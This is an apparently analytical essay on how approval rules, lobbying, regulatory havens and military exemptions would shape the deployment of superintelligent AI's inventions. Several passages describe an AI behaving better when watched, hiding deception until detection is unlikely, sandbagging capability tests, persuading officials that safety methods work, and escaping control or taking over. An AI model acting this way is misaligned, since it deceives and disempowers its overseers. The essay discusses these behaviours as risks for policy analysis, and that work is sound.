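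Audits are much worse at catching rare errors. If the AI gave a false answer about one compound in 1,000, the regulator would need about 3,000 tests for the same chance of finding one. An AI trying to get a single harmful product approved could answer truthfully about everything else and probably pass. An audit also can't quickly check a prediction about what a drug will do after 20 years.

Companies could also exploit the variation between answers that Skadden describes. If a model has a 10% chance of clearing a toxic compound on each run, a company that runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one favourable result to submit. Regulators already know this problem from ordinary trials, where companies used to publish the good results and withhold the rest. As with trials, the remedy is to make companies register their plans in advance, in this case which model they will use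 and how many times they will run it.

A second AI from a different developer could act as reviewer. This helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes, but AIs trained on the same scientific papers may share the errors in those papers.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is a sensible starting point. Under it, a company has to provide more support for an AI model the more a decision depends on the model and the more harm a mistake would do. The agency has already received about 1,000 submissions with AI elements, and companies want worked examples of what it will accept, according to RAPS's *DIA* report on AI in submissions. Companies and academics similarly asked for specific goals and measures for a proposed FDA pilot of AI in early trials, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (2026).

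The same reasoning suggests that regulators could accept AI evidence for the early stages of drug development well before they accept it for the final ones. If an AI wrongly predicts that a drug is harmless to the liver, cautious dosing in Phase 1 will often expose the mistake while only a few dozen volunteers are taking the drug. But no later trial will catch a faulty AI-built control group in the last trial before approval, so the mistake could go unnoticed until the public takes the drug.

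### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is already loosening a requirement in stages, though the requirement applies to prescriptions rather than new drugs. Its AI office can temporarily suspend some state rules so that companies can try out a product under supervision. The state first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

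For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

In the first stage the AI saves the patient a visit, but a doctor must still approve every prescription, so doctors' time limits how many patients can be treated. In the second stage patients no longer wait for the doctor, but the doctor does nearly as much checking. The limit nearly disappears only in the third stage, because doctors check a sample of fixed size, which takes the same time whether the AI treats 50 patients a week or 5,000.

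The stages also match the growth of the evidence, up to a point. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If they still find none after 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in the first 500, so the weekly sample has to continue. The sample also guards against an AI that behaves better while doctors are watching. Such an AI could pass the first two stages, but it could not know which of its later prescriptions reviewers would pick.

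Acne is an easy case because a badly chosen cream usually irritates the skin within days, and the patient can stop using it. The drugs on the list have also been through trials already, so the pilot tests only whether an AI can match patients to them. A state that used the same three stages for a new heart drug might reach the 500th patient before the first harm appeared. The method would work for other products if regulators based each stage on how long harm takes to appear as well as the number of patients.

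### Would visible cures break the resistance?

A common forecast is that governments would abandon all of this caution after the first real cures. On this view, once people knew that an AI had designed a drug that reversed Alzheimer's disease, they would demand it, and no elected government could tell them to wait eight years. Besiroglu similarly argues that large gains would make governments lift their restrictions.

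AIDS activists did something similar. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987 after a review of less than four months. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters and demanded faster access to other drugs. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. The patients were dying, they were organised, and they could name the drugs they wanted.

Cures can also make officials more afraid of delaying approval. Regulators who approve a harmful drug face hearings and bad press, but they are rarely blamed for delaying a good one, because nobody knows which patients died waiting. If a drug were visibly curing patients in another country, the families of those who died at home would know to blame the regulator.

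But the public demands drugs it hopes will work, as well as drugs that have been shown to work. In September 2022 the FDA approved Relyvrio for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, after one small trial and a long campaign by patients. A larger trial found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in April 2024. If a superintelligence produced many promising drugs at once, patients would campaign for many of them and could not know beforehand which would work.

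The argument also has an international version, in which a country that keeps its rules falls behind one that drops them. Worry about China is already affecting American drug policy. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Operation Trialblazer, a federal plan to speed up research as American trials lose ground to Chinese ones.

The obvious objection is that if competition forced governments to drop costly rules, they would have regulated nuclear power lightly long ago. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, yet its neighbour Germany closed its last three in April 2023, soon after losing most of its Russian gas. China had badly polluted air and strong economic reasons to build reactors, but it still stopped approving new ones for more than a year after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The United States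 did set deadlines for its nuclear regulator, but not until 2025, 46 years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Defenders of the forecast answer that nuclear power never offered a big enough gain. This argument has some merit. A reactor makes the same electricity as a gas plant, and that electricity might not be cheaper even under lighter rules. A drug that reverses Alzheimer's disease would have no substitute, and an AI that could do most jobs for a fraction of the wage would give a country a much larger advantage than cheap electricity.

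The nuclear example therefore limits the forecast for cures but does not refute it. Governments will probably move fast on deadly diseases, because patients can see what they are missing and can organise to get it. They have much less reason to hurry over power lines, new housing or a crop that prevents blindness in poor children, because the people who would gain are scattered, or young, or don't know that they would gain. The FDA's 2026 record suggests that, even for drugs, pressure may come from a president or a company as easily as from patients.

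### Lobbying and persuasion

Companies that would profit from lighter rules can lobby for them without waiting for public demand. The American drug industry spends well over $300 million a year on federal lobbying, more than any other industry. A firm with a superintelligence and 500 drugs awaiting approval would have far more to gain from changing the law, and far more money to spend on lobbying.

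Companies and professionals sometimes lobby to keep requirements. A company that has already met an expensive requirement may want to keep it because it holds back competitors, and licensed professionals have the same motive to defend the tasks reserved for them.

Collective consent depends on a fair procedure, and campaigners were faking public comments before generative AI existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without permission, and a college student had generated most of the fake comments on the other side. Those comments were crude and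 repetitive, but an AI could write millions of different ones, each with a plausible story about a sick relative.

AI can also change the minds of real voters. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Conversations with the models shifted people's political opinions, mostly by presenting many factual claims. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because few voters would talk to a chatbot about politics for as long as the study's participants did. A superintelligence might be much more persuasive than any of these models.

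If an AI shows voters good evidence that a safety rule causes deaths, and they repeal it, they have consented in the ordinary way. But a vote to drop the rule is very weak evidence of what people would have wanted after hearing the other side if their main source of information about whether products are safe is the AI seeking approval for them, or the company that owns it.

One remedy would be to give the other side an equally good AI. Amodei thinks people facing legal or regulatory action by a government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. The same principle could apply to patient groups, unions and towns at a hearing about a new drug or reactor. It would help only if people could trust the AI advising them, and some would be no better able to check it than the regulator is.

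### After an accident

Governments also tighten rules, usually after a death. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials, regulators added reporting requirements for the whole field, and investors left. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Much of that delay was because the viruses used to carry the genes needed years of improvement, but researchers in the field also blame the loss of money and confidence.

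Faster approval would make such accidents more frequent even if each product were safer. Suppose one new drug in 1,000 causes a disaster. At 50 approvals a year, that means one disaster every 20 years, and at 500 a year, one every two years. If AI-designed drugs were five times safer, 500 approvals a year would still lead to a disaster every ten years, twice as often as before. Voters hear about disasters but seldom about the number of approvals, so they might conclude that AI had made medicine more dangerous even though each drug was safer.

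If one AI-designed drug harmed people, regulators could easily restrict all AI-designed drugs. They can avoid this if they find out quickly which product caused the harm and how often. In April 2021 American authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six women, out of nearly seven million recipients, developed a rare kind of blood clot. They let vaccination resume ten days later with a warning, and the other vaccines stayed in use throughout. They could limit the pause to one vaccine because doctors had been reporting side effects to a national system that existed before the first doses went out.

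## Would companies and states go around the rules?

A ban or queue applies only in the territory of the government that imposes it. A company can bypass a 15-year wait in one country by moving its trials, factories or customers to another. A government can also bypass its own rules by exempting its armed forces from them.

### "Someone would say yes"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the classic argument that companies and states would go around the rules. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that the economic and military advantage of every advance in automation is so large that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government were terrified of it. He also expected safety rules built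 into the machines to fail, because competition would favour versions without them.

Vinge's argument works only if the advance gives its owner an edge over those who abstain, and if somebody outside the ban can build it. The superhuman machines he was writing about would probably meet the first condition, but many of their inventions would not. For example, a country that approves a heart drug five years early improves its pensioners' health but gains no power over its neighbours.

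The researcher Carl Shulman applies the same argument to the factories AI could run. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he accepts that rich countries restrict the building of homes, factories and power plants, but he expects some places to become "regulatory havens". If the United States forbade construction that would make its people vastly richer, he thinks the United Arab Emirates would allow it if that could multiply its own income a hundredfold. He expects that voters elsewhere would see the results and that their governments would fear falling behind militarily.

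Shulman also explains why the history of nuclear power doesn't refute him. France could not ship cheap nuclear electricity to the whole world, so a few permissive countries could capture only a little of the benefit. No country became militarily helpless for lack of civilian reactors. Nuclear weapons did affect military power, and every major power either built them or relied on an ally that had them. He expects an automated economy to create some of the same military pressure and far larger profits than nuclear power offered.

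He leaves open the possibility that regulation could work. He would accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month, to leave time for dealing with dangers, and he thinks the great powers could slow down significantly if they agreed on how to limit each other's military gains. He claims that such a slowdown needs international cooperation, unlike local bans on reactors or engineered crops.

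In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, so a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder agrees that regulation would slow deployment, but he thinks stopping it would be very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and someone would agree to allow it.

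How urgently the United States would need to respond depends on which country allows the technology first. The American economy is about 55 times the size of the UAE's. If the UAE's economy doubled every year and America's barely grew, the UAE would need almost six years to catch up. It would probably need longer, because Binder expects the first doublings to be slow, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time. The United States could watch the results for several years and then change its own rules. It would have far less time if China went first, because China already has more factories than any other country.

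A small haven would also have to import its first robots, chips and machine tools, and it would need access to the AI. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A government that can withhold the best models can slow down a haven without the haven's agreement.

Companies face a version of Vinge's problem too. The University of Chicago Harris School describes a model in which firms race to build dangerous AI even though they fear a catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The model also explains why a firm in the race might sincerely ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

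### Would authoritarian states move faster?

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the nation leading a race to build robot factories could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage if the expansion is fast. It mentions regulation only as one of several things that would affect how fast AI could take over directing human workers.

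Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the summary of a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, also raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial race. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two possible reasons: authoritarian governments can make their people save more, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

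By Binder's figures, an automated economy that reinvested all its output would double about every 12 months, while one that reinvested half would double every 20. After five years, the first would have grown 32-fold and the second eightfold. A democracy whose voters wanted to consume half its output would fall behind a state that reinvested everything by a factor of four over those five years, even with identical technology and no regulation.

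Production of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and motors, moved to where the rules were looser. The Mountain Pass mine in California once supplied most of the world's rare earths. It stopped mining in 2002 after spills of radioactive waste water and years of competition from cheaper Chinese producers, who spent much less on controlling pollution. China now refines about 90% of the world's supply and has used export limits to put pressure on other governments.

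The broader historical evidence is mixed. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, studied most of the world's countries over 200 years, using measures such as steel production, energy consumption and railway freight. They conclude that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage. Part of their explanation is that an autocrat can seize land for a factory, while a democratic government has to negotiate with thousands of owners and fight local opponents in court.

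Heavy industry is not the same as prosperity, though. Dizikes (2019) reports on a study, co-authored by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that found countries that became democratic had a GDP about 20% higher after 25 years than they otherwise would have, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth each year. Both findings can be true, since a government can build many steelworks and still waste much of the steel.

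The average autocracy may be the wrong thing to look at, because a race depends on the few that perform best. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with many autocracies doing badly and a few doing extremely well. The growth rates in these studies are also a small fraction of those Binder describes, so the studies are weak evidence about an automated economy.

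### Próspera and other special zones

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to build a private haven from regulation. Honduras began allowing semi-autonomous zones, called ZEDEs, in 2013. The zones could write many of their own rules but still had to obey the country's constitution and criminal code, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Free cities in Honduras under attack by left-wing regime*. In Próspera, a company can follow the regulations of one of several foreign countries or propose its own, and it needs liability insurance. Under these rules, the start-up Minicircle offered a gene therapy meant to build muscle, which the FDA has not approved, at a reported price of $25,000.

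Honduras's self-governing zones received 50-year concessions, but a new left-wing government repealed the law behind them in 2022, nine years after it was passed. Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reports that the Supreme Court ruled against the zones themselves in September 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional* says that an earlier court, which conservatives had packed, had upheld the zones, and that the new ruling also applied to zones already approved.

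Próspera's owners are seeking compensation from Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. They originally claimed up to $10.8 billion, according to IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026), while Mealey's *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) gives $1.6 billion. This spring the tribunal refused to rule on jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, during the dispute. Its new conservative president, Nasry Asfura, brought the country back in, and its membership took effect on 16 August (Mason, *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*, 2026).

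The zones remain void in law even under a friendlier government, as *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) reported in September. Próspera continues to operate and was still strengthening its hold on Roatán in June, according to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026). On its website, Próspera warns of expropriation, violence and damage to property.

A clinic can work under these conditions because it needs little equipment and its customers pay in advance. Few investors would put a $10 billion robot factory there. A 50-year concession has to survive about 12 elections. If each had a one-in-five chance of producing a government determined to close the zone, the concession would have only a 7% chance of running its full term. An arbitration award might repay the investors, but it would not keep the factory open.

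Zones do much better when a powerful national government wants them. China made Shenzhen a special economic zone in 1980, with lower taxes and looser rules for foreign companies. About 300,000 people lived in the area then, and more than 17 million do now.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such zones for robots. Superintelligent AI arrives during an arms race between the United States and China, and both governments create special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual permits. This is plausible because each government only has to find some land and override whoever objects there, without repealing its national rules or winning over every town. But the zones depend on the arms race, and the scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen. In one of its two endings, the AI uses the industry it has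 built to get rid of people.

### Montana's experimental clinics

Patients may be able to avoid the FDA's requirements without leaving the United States. In May 2025 Montana passed a law letting licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only Phase 1 trials. An earlier state law had already dropped the condition that the patient be terminally ill. Supporters hope to attract medical tourists, especially people who want to slow ageing.

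Most of these drugs would probably not work. At the pass rates in the FDA's guide, only 8% to 10% of the drugs that pass Phase 1 also pass the two later phases, and IntuitionLabs' newer rates imply about 15%. If AI raised the success rate to 90%, Montana's offer would look far more sensible, but patients would need evidence of that rate from trials elsewhere. The clinics are unlikely to supply it, because people who have paid thousands of dollars won't agree to be randomly assigned the drug or a placebo.

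Federal law also limits the Montana route. A company generally may not ship an unapproved drug across state lines for sale, and the federal "right to try" law of 2018 makes an exception only for patients with life-threatening conditions. Making the drug inside Montana might not avoid federal regulation. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against a Colorado clinic that made a stem-cell treatment on site, partly because one ingredient had come from another state. The clinics therefore depend partly on the federal government choosing not to enforce these rules.

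### Armies that certify their own machines

Armed forces have the widest lawful exemption. The American military certifies its own aircraft as fit to fly, and the Navy's reactors need no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress authorised the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in 1951, and it was running on nuclear power by January 1955, almost three years before the first full-scale civilian nuclear plant in the United States. In May 2025 the president ordered the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, with the Army itself as regulator. By contrast, TerraPower expects its civilian plant to take about six years from application to completion.

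Technology that is exempt from civilian certification can still be checked as thoroughly. The Navy has run its reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, using strict training and a few designs that it reuses. But nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether the checks are good, and a government in an arms race may decide to drop them to keep up with its rivals. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI so far, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

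The exemption is much narrower for medicines. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from forcing troops to take an anthrax vaccine because the FDA had not properly approved it for inhaled anthrax. In 2017 Congress considered letting the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products by itself, but left the decision with the FDA and told the agency to act quickly when the military asked.

### Why most sellers come back to the regulator

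North America accounts for about half of the world's spending on medicines, so a company that avoids the FDA gives up the largest market. It can still test a drug abroad, for instance through Australia's quicker scheme for early trials, but the results must eventually satisfy the FDA. In 2022 the agency rejected sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent, after its advisers voted 14 to 1 for another trial. The main study was run only in China and compared the drug with a treatment that American doctors no longer considered the best.

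China's C919 airliner shows that a seller can also depend heavily on foreign suppliers. The Chinese regulator certified the plane in 2022, but almost all of its buyers have been Chinese. In 2025 Europe's aviation regulator said its approval would take another three to six years. A joint venture of American and French companies makes the plane's engines, and the American government suspended their export licences for several weeks that summer. China can approve aircraft for its own large market, but it can't make foreign airlines fly them.

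Insurance often has a similar effect. A dozen mutual insurers, most of them in Europe, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going shipping for liability, and many ports turn away ships without credible insurance. After Western governments restricted insurance for Russian oil cargoes in 2022, Russia gathered a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of ageing tankers, many with obscure insurers. A determined state can evade this pressure if it accepts older ships and worse insurance, but a start-up selling driverless cars could hardly do the same.

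Regulators also copy one another. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and dozens of countries followed before the FAA grounded it too, two days after China. Approvals can spread as easily. Britain authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, and Bahrain, Canada and the United States did so within ten days. If one respected regulator accepted an AI's simulations in place of a trial, smaller agencies that rely on its judgement might soon accept them too.

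### Gene-edited babies since 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the change on to their children. A third edited child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

No later birth from an edited embryo had come to light by the end of 2025, although the tools are cheap, thousands of IVF clinics handle embryos every day, and some parents would pay. This suggests that bypassing the rules is harder than Vinge's argument implies. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans in 2019 to edit embryos, but did not go ahead after his country's health ministry called it premature. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant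 policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly permitted it. The United States has no outright ban, but every year since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering an application.

Several start-ups are now testing this restraint. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included OpenAI's Sam Altman and that it had looked at working in the UAE, which Shulman uses as his example of a haven. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, also wants to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Both companies said they would begin with laboratory research, not pregnancies. Earlier in 2025, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year moratorium.

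The case is encouraging for people who think restraint can last, but there is currently little to gain from breaking the rules. Editing embryos still risks unintended changes to their DNA, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo instead. A scientist who broke the rules would risk prison and their career for a small medical benefit. Governments wouldn't gain an advantage over their rivals either, at least not until the edited child grew up about 20 years later. If a superintelligence made editing safe and able to prevent many common diseases, restraint would be much harder to maintain.

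### One willing host or many willing users

A new weapon can be deployed if just one country is willing, because the people it affects cannot refuse it. Vinge's argument is strongest for weapons, since a state that builds better drones or missiles gains power over countries that banned them. Computer attacks face even fewer obstacles because they don't require approval for a factory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and gives cyberspace as an example. It also accepts that experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technology in general.

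Ordinary software can get around one country's rules fairly easily, because it can be written in another country and downloaded. A government can still keep it out of hospitals and courts. A chip design is also a file, and no agency has to certify it, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. They all depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML, so a few governments could stop an advanced chip from being made even if every other country would allow it.

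Robot factories fall in between. Importing countries usually check whether a product is safe, but seldom whether the factory that made it had a zoning permit. A haven could therefore avoid its customers' rules about land, labour and pollution and still sell them most of its goods, as China did with rare earths. Importing governments could impose tariffs or demand proof of how the goods were made, but the haven could still use the robots at home and sell to other countries.

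Medicines and vehicles need the consent of many users and of the authorities that protect them. A driverless car approved in Dubai can't be used in Chicago until Illinois allows it on the road. Patients can get around this by flying abroad for a treatment that works in one dose, such as a gene therapy, but one trip isn't enough for the heart drug, which is a daily pill. The FDA sometimes lets patients bring in up to three months' supply of an unapproved drug for a serious condition, but that is a slow and expensive way to treat millions of people.

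A host country with a large population can also supply the users. A heart drug approved only in China could reach a population of 1.4 billion, several times that of the United States, and its maker could make a good profit without applying to the FDA. American patients would still have to wait, but if Chinese hospitals recorded the results honestly and shared them, the FDA would soon have far more evidence about the drug than any trial could provide.

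## Do the limits bind those who ignore the law?

A drug company that moves its trials to China still has to ask for permission, but a criminal group does not ask. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would not ask either once it was out of their control.

Approval and consent requirements delay only people who would accept a refusal. Suppose AI could design either a dangerous virus or a vaccine against it in a day. Whoever released the virus would skip clinical trials, but the vaccine's makers would still have to run them. In 2020, that took most of a year even with government help. An outbreak that began with ten cases and doubled every week would pass 10,000 cases in ten weeks.

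How much these limits bind an AI depends on how it operates. A misaligned AI working inside a lawful company would get its factories and robots through that company, so permits and zoning rules would slow it down along with everyone else. Those rules would hardly matter to an AI that could get what it wanted with computers and persuasion alone.

### Would the economy change first?

In a long written exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) argued about how much the world economy would change before AI became dangerous. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI escaping human control. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who works on the same problem.

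Christiano expected large economic effects first, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so everyone would notice. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on its usual trend until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's first reason was human limits on deploying new technology. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and bureaucracy caused the rest of the wait. Cheaper houses and better aircraft would run into similar rules. He concluded that a moderately clever AI would add little to output, and that only an AI clever enough to get around the rules altogether, acting "without FDA approval", would make a large difference.

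He also thought prototypes exist long before products reach the market. In his view, the company that built the fatal AI might be able to make a true self-driving car with the same technology, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that danger can have a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the chain reaction dies out. At 1.001 it grows, and after 10,000 generations one neutron has become about 22,000. He thought AI that improves itself might behave the same way. He also expected deception to have a threshold. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait rather than risk being caught, so people would not get a small disaster as a warning before the large one.

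Christiano replied that a slightly weaker AI would exist before the fatal one, and that it would be worth a fortune, so investors would already have built it and put it to work. He listed things it could improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it improbable that all of them would. Yudkowsky answered that regulators in rich countries make the same mistakes with remarkable consistency, and gave their shared refusal to open their borders as an example.

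Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, with one important exception. He would expect a sudden takeoff if people at first would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing.

### What has happened since 2021

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 2022, which fits both forecasts because neither man gave a date. Christiano pointed out at the time that his opponent could not win a bet on growth until the world ended. Some of their other statements are easier to check:

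- **Investment.** Christiano put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. Yudkowsky had thought such growth unlikely unless AI found large profits that bureaucracy couldn't block.
- **Coding tools.** Christiano suggested that tools like OpenAI's Codex might quickly earn something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would mean at most $160 million by 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code alone reached annualised sales of $1 billion that year, within six months of its public release. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as coding.
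- **Chips.** Christiano expected competitors to wear away the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips. Instead, the company's gross margin rose from about 62% in its 2021 financial year to 75% in 2025.
- **Driverless cars.** Christiano thought they would very likely be in wide use before any catastrophe. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities, but most towns still have no such service.

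The investment supports Christiano's view that AI would become valuable in steps and attract enormous sums well before it was superintelligent. Growth has been fastest in software, which needs few permits, and this supports Yudkowsky's account of where bureaucracy holds AI back. Neither result is much evidence about whether AI becomes dangerous at some threshold, since an economy could absorb useful AI for years and still reach one.

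### Kokotajlo's case against GDP as a warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, argued that danger could come first even if Christiano was right that AI would advance gradually. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before any visible catastrophe.

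The argument compares two dates. Suppose AI gains the abilities needed for faster growth in year *G*, and growth picks up *g* years later. It gains the abilities needed to cause a point of no return in year *D*, and people lose control *d* years after that. The point of no return comes first if

*D* + *d* < *G* + *g*.

For example, suppose AI could transform industry by 2030, but approval and uptake took eight years, so growth accelerated in 2038. If dangerous abilities arrived in 2033 and took two years to have their effect, the point of no return would come in 2035. Cutting approval and uptake to three years would bring the acceleration forward to 2033, in time to serve as a warning. Human limits lengthen the delay before growth accelerates (*g*) but have little effect on the delay before dangerous abilities have their effect (*d*), except where a dangerous AI also needs permits. They might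 postpone the arrival of those abilities (*D*) if poor sales left AI companies with less money for research.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why *d* might be short. Speeding up the whole economy requires new factories, new products and AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single AI that cost $1 million a day to run could be worth running to advise a political faction. A misaligned AI might not need to seize power. If only a small group were calling for more safeguards, it would only have to persuade officials that the existing safety method worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so already. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, so that little of its work reached the market.

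His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. The 1700 date is too early for much of Asia, since the Mughal and Qing empires still produced nearly half the world's output then. But Britain was the dominant power in India by about 1820, so even with a later date, GDP growth would have come too late to serve as a warning.

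One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and by then AI could probably do enough to cause at least one kind of point of no return. This is a good reason not to wait for GDP growth to speed up, but it doesn't establish whether faster growth or the point of no return will come first. He says the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years later.

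Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better signal. Investors react years before a product reaches most customers. But share prices depend on expected profits, so they could fall after a ban on selling AI's inventions even while the AI kept improving. Investors also can't value abilities that a company keeps secret.

### Abilities that stay in the laboratory

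Strict rules on products could make people underestimate AI. If a system could run a hospital ward and design a reactor, but its country allowed it to do neither, the public would know it as a program that drafts emails. Politicians who judged AI by its effect on the economy might decide that warnings about AI were exaggerated and that the AI itself needed no safety rules. Meanwhile, the developer could keep improving the system, because drug and aviation regulators have no say over research inside an AI company.

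The unused abilities could also come into use all at once if a government suddenly dropped its rules or the AI stopped obeying them. Christiano describes a similar jump in his exception, though he was writing about people choosing not to use AI for AI research. Rules on medicines and cars don't prevent AI research, so they do more to hide AI's abilities than to limit their growth.

This worry is weaker in fields where no one needs a permit to demonstrate what AI can do. Anyone can check a mathematical proof or try a coding tool, and both have made AI's progress obvious. A company applying for approval also has to show its evidence to a regulator, so the process reveals some abilities that would otherwise stay private.

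Governments can require outsiders to test an AI's abilities before its release, as Amodei proposes, instead of inferring them from the economy. They could extend this requirement to systems that a company uses only internally. However, an AI might deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability.

### Controlling what an offender needs

An unlawful project still needs materials, equipment, money and people. Between 1964 and 1967, a few young physicists with no access to classified information produced a credible nuclear bomb design at the request of an American government laboratory. Yet no terrorist group is known to have built a bomb, largely because governments guard the enriched uranium and plutonium. A superintelligence would make designs of all kinds much easier to get, so control over physical inputs would matter more than it does now.

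In biology, one such input is synthetic DNA. Researchers send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Some laboratories can make DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

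The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

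- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years;
- sell only benchtop machines that refuse jobs the screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under verified conditions.

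NIST will also test suppliers and their software instead of relying on companies' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

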